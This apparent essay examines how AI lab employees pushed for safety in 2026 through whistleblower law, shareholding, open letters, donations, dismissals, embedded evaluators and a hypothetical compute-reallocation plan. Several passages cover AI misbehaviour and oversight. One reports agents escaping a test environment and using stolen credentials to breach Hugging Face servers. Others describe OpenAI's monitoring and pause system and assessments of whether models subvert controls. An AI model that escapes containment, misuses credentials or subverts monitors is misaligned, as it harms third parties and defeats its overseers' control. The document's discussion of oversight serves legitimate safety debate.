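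Staff at the BBC ran into this problem in 1977, when their union threatened to block the satellite broadcast of a football final because viewers in South Africa, then under apartheid, could receive it. In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. Parliament has since narrowed the definition, so his suggestion is an uncertain guide. Still, DeepMind staff have asked for something very similar, a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and of their four demands it is the one they could most plausibly strike over.

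Lab employees who want more safety work could frame their demands around their own duties rather than how the company runs its business. For example, instead of demanding that the lab devote 20% of its compute to safety, they could demand that no engineer has to help release a model before the safety team has finished testing it. That demand would not directly shift any compute to safety, but a lab that couldn't release a model without the tests would have a strong reason to pay for them.

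### Who may talk about the risks

Employees who can't make management negotiate may still be able to warn others. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects those responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on how they are handling the report.

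The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public. It also leaves out most of the workforce, although California generally protects employees who report that their employer is breaking the law. An engineer who thinks the lab spends too little on safety has no violation to report unless the lab has failed to do something the act requires, such as following its own published safety framework.

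British law protects a wider group, since any worker can report a danger to health or safety, and a contract cannot remove that right. Workers who go to the press must meet stricter conditions. Usually they must have raised the problem elsewhere first or have a good reason for not doing so.

The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* summarises Washington Post reporting that DeepMind researchers were petitioning management in early November 2026 to remove the lifetime ban on criticising the company from their contracts, so they could discuss AI's risks publicly. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and it had already begun dropping it from new contracts. That did little for the existing staff who had signed the petition. One of them argued that a clause the company can't enforce serves mainly to intimidate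 people.

By 1 December the company was preparing to amend the old contracts as well. Steinhorn credits this to the public campaign Sofia Liguori ran after she resigned. The petition probably helped too, though Google had less to lose from this change than from any of the union's demands.

Removing the clause would let researchers say that they think Google is moving too fast, but they would still have a duty of confidentiality. A conversion plan depends on facts a lab keeps secret, such as how many chips each team has. Staff could show such a plan to management, but they could lose their jobs if they published it with the figures. Outsiders would find the plan hard to judge if the figures were left out. Staff could avoid the problem by asking the lab to publish the share of compute it spends on safety, which a plan could then cite.

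### What employees' shares can do

Many lab employees own part of their company, but Anthropic's staff could not use their votes to win what they can't get through bargaining. The co-founders hold a majority, so they would win even if every other stockholder voted against them. Employees don't choose the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Alphabet's two co-founders also control a majority of its votes, so DeepMind staff with Alphabet shares are in much the same position.

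The few votes that Anthropic employees hold through their special stock could be important if the founders and the trust came into conflict. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders can overrule the trust when employees side with them, employees could protect the trust by withholding their support. They couldn't use those votes to make either side spend more on safety. They might also help the founders remove the check instead. OpenAI's staff did something similar in 2023, when they backed their chief executive against the board.

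Stockholders in a listed company can also propose resolutions for its annual meeting. These are usually advisory, and American securities rules have long allowed companies to leave out proposals about their "ordinary business", which is another term for management prerogative. A resolution asking Anthropic to report how it divides its compute would be more likely to reach a vote than one telling the company how to divide it, but it would still need the founders' support to pass.

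A lawsuit might be more promising, though winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance profit against its public purpose. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Since Anthropic's flotation in November 2026, a handful of long-serving researchers could probably reach that threshold together. But a court will accept the directors' decision if they were well informed, had no personal stake in it and did not choose something no sensible person would approve. A board that considered a safety plan carefully and then spent the money on growth would very likely meet that test.

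Even bringing such a case would be difficult at OpenAI. It is also a public benefit corporation but is not yet listed, so the 2% threshold applies in full. Employees sold shares in October 2025 at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, so a 2% stake would have been worth $10 billion. After OpenAI restructured that month, its non-profit foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints all the directors and can remove them, however many shares employees own.

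OpenAI's employees may get more use out of the terms on which the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed that restructuring. Those terms require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not its stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. It is unclear whether dividing up compute counts as such a question. But the attorneys general have the power to ask, and an employee would not need to own shares to bring them evidence that the board had put revenue ahead of safety.

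## What lab employees asked for on safety in 2026, and what changed

Labour law gives lab staff almost no say in what their employers build, so those who campaigned on safety in 2026 relied on open letters, arguments at work and their own money. At OpenAI they got a public statement about political lobbying, and the company's president later dropped a $25 million donation. OpenAI also gave outside evaluators access, though on narrower terms than its chief executive had promised. A security breach in July explains some of these changes better than the campaigns do. None of the campaigners published a plan for moving compute or people.

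### A letter to the government

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that leads to their successors. More than 1,300 people signed, including executives. Of these, 394 were OpenAI employees, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them that autumn.

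The letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for governments to have the means to slow AI development if they ever decided to. Supporting this did not require a lab to change what it was doing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Writing to the government made sense. No lab wants to slow down alone, and labs that agree among themselves to do so may break competition law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that American labs could coordinate. No employer can grant that waiver or negotiate limits with other countries.

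But the signatories asked nothing of their employers, so no manager had to refuse them or give anything up. The executives' signatures also make the letter hard to read as pressure on the labs. If Lucas's directors had signed the stewards' letter to the industry secretary, the minister would have found it more persuasive, but we would have learned nothing from it about what the stewards could make the directors do.

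In September, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports him accepting that a shift of focus to safety would have drawbacks. His stated reason for thinking it worthwhile was to maintain public confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, had coined the term "pacing", so the campaigners had supplied at least the vocabulary.

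The government's main response so far has been an accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes these steps as voluntary, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". None of the steps limits the pace of development or involves another country. The accord leaves open making the steps law, but that would still not give the 1,300 what they asked for.

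*Pacing the Frontier* was a petition, unusual because the petitioners' employers supported it. It did not propose what any lab should do with its own chips or staff.

### Staff object to their president's donations

OpenAI employees had a more specific complaint about Greg Brockman, the company's president. He was a leading backer of Leading the Future, a political network built around a super PAC. A super PAC is a US committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The network had opposed candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI developers, although it says it supports federal regulation and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation. Brockman and his wife Anna had committed $50 million to the network and paid half of it, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

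Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that in May, employees met with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, and pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. One of them called the meeting tense.

On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered them by previewing a blog post for staff. OpenAI wrote in the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement. His colleague Shantanu Jain pointed out that they could now show it to congressional staff.

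Transformer found the post incomplete. Lehane had advised on setting up the network, and OpenAI did not deny that he had picked one of the network's two leaders. In May, the head of Build American AI, an affiliated group, had written in a text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both say the company never gave the network money. The group's head may have regarded Brockman's money as OpenAI's, the same confusion employees had complained about.

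In the same post, OpenAI had affirmed that employees were free to donate to political groups in a personal capacity, which defended Brockman's gifts and also protected colleagues who wanted to oppose him. By mid-July, seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backing candidates who favour tighter safety rules. Wolfe was one of them, so the June statement had evidently not settled the matter for him.

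One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of the total. He said four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. The other gifts Fearn itemises were $5,000 each. They show that several researchers were willing to oppose their president publicly, but they are not evidence that many would spend heavily to do so. The Brockmans had given more than a hundred times as much as the seven together.

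The researchers' jobs probably attracted more attention than the size of their donations. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, said the people with the best view of the risks were worried. She also saw the donations as a sign that OpenAI's staff felt able to oppose their leaders openly, which employees at many companies would hesitate to do.

Brockman later decided not to give the remaining $25 million. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) credits the staff, drawing on internal Slack messages. The messages are better evidence than timing alone, and they make this one of the clearest cases in 2026 of lab employees changing a leader's decision. Brockman may have had other reasons too. In July, Bruce Freed of the non-profit Center for Political Accountability warned that top executives' contributions can pose a serious risk to their companies.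 OpenAI's policies were also by then moving away from those of the network's other large donors.

The network kept the Brockmans' first $25 million and $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The second instalment was Brockman's own money, so cancelling it freed none for safety work at OpenAI. Like the Google employees who opposed Project Maven, the staff had stopped something they disliked. They had not proposed another use for the cancelled $25 million, and had no standing to do so.

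### OpenAI switches sides on an Illinois bill

Employees also objected to OpenAI's lobbying. The company had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Transformer reports that in the weeks after staff expressed disappointment, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Some employees believe they influenced the change, but OpenAI denies that internal debate drove its policy.

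The order of events fits the employees' account, but OpenAI also had a strategic reason to change its position. Lehane was promoting what he called "reverse federalism", in which similar laws in a few large states become the model for a national one. OpenAI had named SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 as possible models. A company that expects regulation may prefer three similar state laws to fifty different ones, and opposing the strongest of the three would have undermined that plan. Staff may have sped up a change that Lehane's team would eventually have made.

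If the employees did influence the decision, it could outlast everything else they won. The governor signed SB 315 in July. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A new chief executive could end a voluntary audit programme, but not an audit required by law. OpenAI was one of many organisations with a view on the bill, so its staff can claim at most a small share of the credit for the law.

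### Three dismissals

Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked with people outside the company as part of their jobs.

Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July breach. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

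OpenAI said publicly that it had "parted ways" with the three safety researchers after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a breach of trust, said its work required a high degree of trust, and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not publicly specify what each researcher had done. OpenAI also sent staff an internal memo (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

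The researchers told a different story in their letter, which they addressed to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak and colleagues denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their own work. They then answered for each person's conduct:

- Korbak had communicated with METR within OpenAI's policies, which the company was still developing during an unprecedented investigation.
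- Balesni had been seeking commitments from several labs to keep their models monitorable. He had discussed this with board members and executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She later asked for the access to be removed, but the IT department failed to do it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

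Both accounts could be partly true. A policy may be clear in writing while colleagues routinely interpret it loosely, and a company can decide to enforce it strictly after a leak. The researchers say the rules changed during the investigation, which makes an honest disagreement about the limits more plausible. But if the rules were still changing, it is harder to see why OpenAI dismissed people over them without a warning. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing more sensitive information or discussing former employees' conduct. The researchers had an interest in presenting their actions favourably.

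The reason for the firings is also disputed. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, which OpenAI denied (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. His account supports both the company's claim that the firings were over the handling of information and the researchers' claim that they were over safety work, because Korbak's safety work partly consisted of giving METR information.

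California's SB 53 would probably have been little help to Korbak or Balesni. Its whistleblower protection doesn't cover cooperating with an evaluator that OpenAI itself had hired, as Korbak was doing, or negotiating with other labs, as Balesni was.

The researchers ended with recommendations instead of asking for their jobs back. They wanted OpenAI to:

- keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company;
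- preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and not go ahead with developments that would reduce it further;
- reaffirm that staff could raise concerns, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR. It did not, and six weeks later METR was one of the first evaluators in the new programme. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not want to eliminate outside scrutiny altogether. The programme also indirectly answered the researchers' request for clear rules on contact with outsiders.

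### From "employee-like access" to embedded assessors

On 12 September, about three weeks before the dismissals, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei had just announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

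OpenAI started to define the promise ten days later. It published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gave the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such delays are normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But it means OpenAI was already setting conditions before it dismissed anyone.

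On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Chooses its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed provisionally |
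| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no results on internal-only models may appear publicly |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Unlike ordinary employees, the assessors mostly can't browse internal messages, ask a stranger in another team what went wrong, or follow up a rumour. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them could read OpenAI's Slack and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

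Apollo has also agreed to limits on publishing what it hears. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing mistaken gossip about OpenAI, but it also gives engineers less reason to mention problems.

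Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides on their requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the arrangement.

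The assessors won some protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls what its report concludes. It will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, a body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will therefore see any findings that management keeps out of the public version. This gives employees' concerns another way to reach the directors, but only if an assessor is investigating the subject they are worried about.

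OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the organisations chosen but thinks the programme plainly falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI connected the programme with its White House commitments and did not mention the pledge. Including four outside organisations looks generous compared with the accord, but it looks like a retreat from the "employee-like access" that the dismissed researchers had asked for.

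The programme is a mixed result for staff who want clearer rules. Employees can now find out which conversations with an assessor OpenAI permits, which should make it easier to avoid losing their jobs as Korbak and his colleagues did. But the permitted conversations are much more restricted than those Korbak and his colleagues describe as normal while they worked there. OpenAI had legitimate secrets to protect, and somebody had recently leaked some of them. Even so, an evaluator who can't talk freely to staff will have trouble learning which questions to ask.

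### What the July breach and the rivals explain

All of these changes came after an event that employees did not plan, except the June statement and probably the switch on the Illinois bill. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task.

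A company whose product has broken into somebody else's computers has to reassure customers and regulators whatever its staff think. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. This was an early version of what Altman promised two weeks later. NPR reports that he made the promise after details of the attack had shaken the field. He had told his staff that he was open to slowing down, at a time when public concern about escaping models was already high.

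Anthropic's promise explains the timing even better. Altman made his own within about a day and presented it as a match. For once competition encouraged caution, since OpenAI would have looked reckless beside its closest rival by refusing. Researchers whom both labs wanted to keep were also watching, so employees may have influenced Altman without organising anything. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic four days earlier had just reminded both companies that researchers could leave.

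Political pressure then affected what happened to the promise. The September accord committed six companies to external auditors, and in December the White House set dates. The companies are to hire an auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, journalists and employees can check whether the companies meet these dates, and Altman's pledge had no such dates.

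Altman promised outside assessors almost four weeks before the dismissed researchers' letter, so the letter can't have caused the promise. At most, it made the promise harder for OpenAI to abandon quietly, and OpenAI would have needed some kind of external auditor under the accord anyway. The researchers' earlier work probably mattered more. Without staff who knew METR and wanted the investigation to succeed, METR might have learned less about the breach, and the case for letting evaluators in would have been weaker.

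The employees' influence is easiest to see in the June statement. They had asked OpenAI to clarify its relationship with Leading the Future, and it did so a few weeks later, before the breach, the accord or Anthropic's promise. Reporters had also been asking about the network, so employees were not the only source of pressure, but the company's strategy chief presented the statement to them first. The request was also easy to meet, because OpenAI could separate itself from a political group without giving up revenue or compute.

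### How close staff came to a conversion plan

The donors and the critics of Leading the Future wanted OpenAI's leaders to stop supporting a particular kind of politics, but they did not propose redirecting the company's own resources. The dismissed researchers came somewhat closer to a conversion plan, since they named a programme for OpenAI to carry out and a type of model it should not develop. But they did not estimate how many people or chips these demands would require, or how much capability OpenAI would give up by keeping its models easy to monitor.

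Some of the work that most resembled a conversion plan happened before the dismissals, without any campaign. Wang had worked on safety cases as part of her job, and OpenAI now designs some of its outside assessments to complement safety cases. Researchers who persuade managers to fund a programme like that do move some staff and compute, though only a little. Management can end the programme at any time, but it could also end a conversion plan it had accepted voluntarily.

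Balesni made a more ambitious attempt to get commitments from several labs at once, so that none would lose ground to the others by giving up a more capable design that people can't monitor. He had to share enough with competitors and outside experts for them to take the proposal seriously, and OpenAI dismissed him after an investigation into the handling of sensitive information. Anyone who drafts a plan for more than one lab will face the same risk unless their employer agrees in advance on what they may share.

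## What moving compute and staff toward safety would take

Lab employees have not yet published a plan for moving compute to safety, but OpenAI's management once promised to move some. In July 2023 it pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had at the time to research on controlling future AI systems. The main team doing that research reportedly never got close to that amount, and OpenAI had worded the promise so loosely that no outsider could have proved OpenAI broke it.

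### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on aligning superintelligent AI. The new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to solve the core technical problems in that time.

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge covered 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", so later purchases would not increase the amount. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips at the time, including firm orders, the pledge would cover 20,000 of them. Once the company had a million chips, those 20,000 would be 2% of the total. Anyone who remembered the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's compute" would have expected 200,000.

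The timing was even vaguer. According to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team 1% in the first year, a twentieth of what the first schedule required, and still claimed to be keeping its promise. The company had also written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it might have counted those teams' compute toward the promise too.

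About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that its compute never came near 20%, however the 20% was interpreted. The team received an ordinary budget, which management reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

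Five sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after the staff revolt of November 2023, when Sutskever lost his standing in the company, while another said the team had been short from the beginning. Either way, the team seems to have relied on one senior person to argue for its compute. When Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the shortage is easy to believe. Its size is much harder to establish. OpenAI had not published its total compute, a method for measuring the 20%, or a date for reporting progress, and no auditor was involved. People who knew the numbers also risked losing their equity if they talked about them.

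### What the labs disclose now

Labs still tend to describe their safety effort without giving numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI's risks, addressing them and informing the public. That could mean 5% or 30%. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. If safety research used 5% of that, which is a guess, its compute cost about $200 million.

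The 2026 figures are more specific, though each covers only one programme. In November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving technical staff out of capabilities work. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that dozens of people had already moved from the teams that train and run its models to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads.

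This is a real transfer of staff, far larger than the whole Superalignment team. But outsiders don't know how many people Anthropic employs on each side, so they can't say what share of its workforce now works on safety. Amodei also calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The safety leads who publicly backed Jacob Coxon in September may have helped bring about the transfer, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

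OpenAI's best-known figure is the roughly 20% overhead for its new monitoring. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute to investigate the July breach, a tiny amount for a company of that size.

### Why a monitoring bill is not a research budget

The 20% for monitoring and the 20% for Superalignment measure different things and match by coincidence, so the monitoring figure is not a late fulfilment of the Superalignment one.

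OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or word fragment, that it reads or writes. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

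OpenAI says monitoring adds roughly 20% to "the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between kinds of work. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. A lab that monitored 30% of its compute this way would use about 6% more compute overall. Constantin reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost on to customers.

If a lab counted monitoring toward a safety target, it could get closer to the target by training more dangerous models, because the cost of monitoring depends on how much risky work the lab does. A lab that runs twice as many risky experiments pays twice as much to monitor them, and if it cancels them, it pays nothing. Its budget for safety research can stay the same in both cases. Monitoring also serves a different purpose from research. It may catch a model that is stealing a password, while research might teach the lab to train a successor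 that wouldn't try.

### An illustrative conversion plan

The following plan is for an imaginary lab, and all its numbers are invented. The lab has 1,000 technical staff and spends 5% of its compute on safety research. Its employees want to raise that share to 20% within a year.

The drafters would start with a baseline, which could be safety's average share of compute over the past four quarters. They could calculate it from the records labs need to allocate chips, which show which team ran which job, on which chips and for how long. Weighting each chip by its performance would keep management from meeting the target with old hardware. The lab would publish only the percentage, which would reveal little to competitors about how many chips it owns.

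Defining safety research is harder. One test is whether the lab would still want a project if the results made no model more capable or easier to sell. The drafters could use this test to divide spending among three accounts:

- Safety research that passes the test counts toward the 20%.
- Monitoring, security and the tests that a lab must run before a release appear separately and do not count.
- Work with both purposes, such as training models to follow instructions more reliably, also appears separately and does not count.

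Teams would classify each project before it starts, when they can't yet know which label will be convenient. The definition would still exclude some valuable work. In 2023 OpenAI's stated goal for superalignment was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and such a system could presumably do a good deal of capabilities research too. Under this plan, much of the lab's most ambitious safety project would not have counted as safety work. That seems better than counting every project that has a safety argument, because nearly every project at a frontier lab has one.

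Anthropic already has to draw a similar line. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. Anthropic must therefore decide which requests count as safety work. Employees could ask the company to publish its criteria, and drafters at other labs could borrow them.

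The plan also has to name projects that can use the extra chips.

| Project | Share of compute now | Share after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training deliberately misaligned models and checking whether the lab's tests catch them | 1% | 5% |
| Repeating training runs with different methods to see which ones lead models to cheat | 1% | 6% |
| Studying models' internal activity for signs of deception | 2% | 4% |
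| Using models to attack the lab's own containment | 1% | 3% |
| Access for outside researchers | 0% | 2% |
| Total | 5% | 20% |

Safety work of this kind has precedents at OpenAI. In 2023 the company planned to train misaligned models on purpose, and by August 2026 it was investing in using its own models to test its security boundaries.

Staff would have to move with the compute, since a few dozen researchers would struggle to make good use of a fifth of a large lab's supply. The plan might transfer 120 of the 1,000 staff, including engineers who know how to run very large jobs, on the same pay and equity terms. A right to return after a year would attract more volunteers but would also make the transfer easier to undo.

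The timetable would follow the lab's quarterly budgets, with safety's share rising from 5% to 8%, 12%, 16% and then 20%. If a project fell behind, its chips would go to another safety project instead of back to the general pool. The lab would answer requests for extra compute in writing, with reasons, within a week. Drafters could ask for safety work to get priority when chips are short. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it moved safety and alignment work into its newly secured research environments while many other jobs waited.

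Finally, an outside assessor embedded in the lab would check the numbers. The assessor could pick jobs at random from the records, ask the teams what each job was for, and report safety's share to the board's safety committee and the public. The report would carry more weight if it had consequences for the lab. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that documentation included the quarterly share, a lab that had missed its target would have to explain why before training further.

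### How far behind would the lab fall?

Raising safety research from 5 units of compute in every 100 to 20 cuts everything else from 95 units to 80. The resulting delay is the time the lab's growth takes to bring the 80 back up to 95. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates the growth rate from the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. If the lab's compute grows at that rate, the delay d in months solves 80 × 2^(d/9) = 95, so d = 9 × log₂(95/80), or about 2.2 months.

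The delay happens only once, so a year later the lab would still be 2.2 months behind where it would have been, as long as it kept growing at the same rate. The table shows the delay in months for other targets and growth rates, always starting from 5%.

| Safety's new share | Compute doubles every 6 months | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
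| 30% | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 8.3 | 11.1 |

A lab whose compute grows faster loses less time. The calculation also makes several debatable assumptions. It uses 5% as the starting point, which no lab's accounts confirm, and applies an industry-wide growth rate to one company. It also assumes that a model's abilities depend on compute alone and that the lab cuts all its other uses of compute in equal proportion.

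That last assumption is probably the most misleading. A lab that needs revenue would protect the chips that serve its customers. Epoch AI estimates that running models for customers took about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If the imaginary lab kept 40 units for its customers, its capabilities research would have to fall from 55 units to 40, and the delay would be 4.1 months.

Moving senior people could add to the delay, and so could relying on AI to help build AI. Anthropic explains in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to its models, which speeds up the work. If a lab's next model is two months late, the lab also has to wait two months longer for that model's help with research, so the delay could grow beyond two months.

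Other factors would shorten the delay. Managers would presumably cut their least promising experiments first, so a 16% cut in compute should reduce results by less than 16%. Better training methods also improve models without extra chips, though researchers need compute to discover them. Safety research might also prevent some expensive interruptions. After the July breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

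The 2.2 months is best read as a rough guide to scale, and it's a long time by the labs' own standards. Anthropic has pushed the main training of its next model back from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "A six-week delay is very substantial." He notes that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a transfer on the scale of the illustration could erase most of the top lab's lead.

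### Rivals and investors

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* sets out the standard objection, that any lab slowing down alone would fall behind its competitors. Each lab therefore carries on, even if all of them would prefer that they all slow down.

The labs' conduct in 2026 doesn't quite fit this model, because two of them did slow down alone. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). When OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic said it saw no need to do the same, but Anthropic delayed its own model three months later. Competition apparently lets a lab slow down for a few weeks, but nobody has tested whether it allows a slowdown of several months or a permanent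 change in how a lab divides its chips.

Recruitment may give employees a way to make rivals follow their lab's example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Researchers with several offers could do the same for a conversion plan by asking each lab what its safety share is and explaining their choice to the labs they reject.

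Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but points out that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what researchers want. His larger objection is that the method looks like a poor trade. Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz considers even the best current safety practice badly inadequate.

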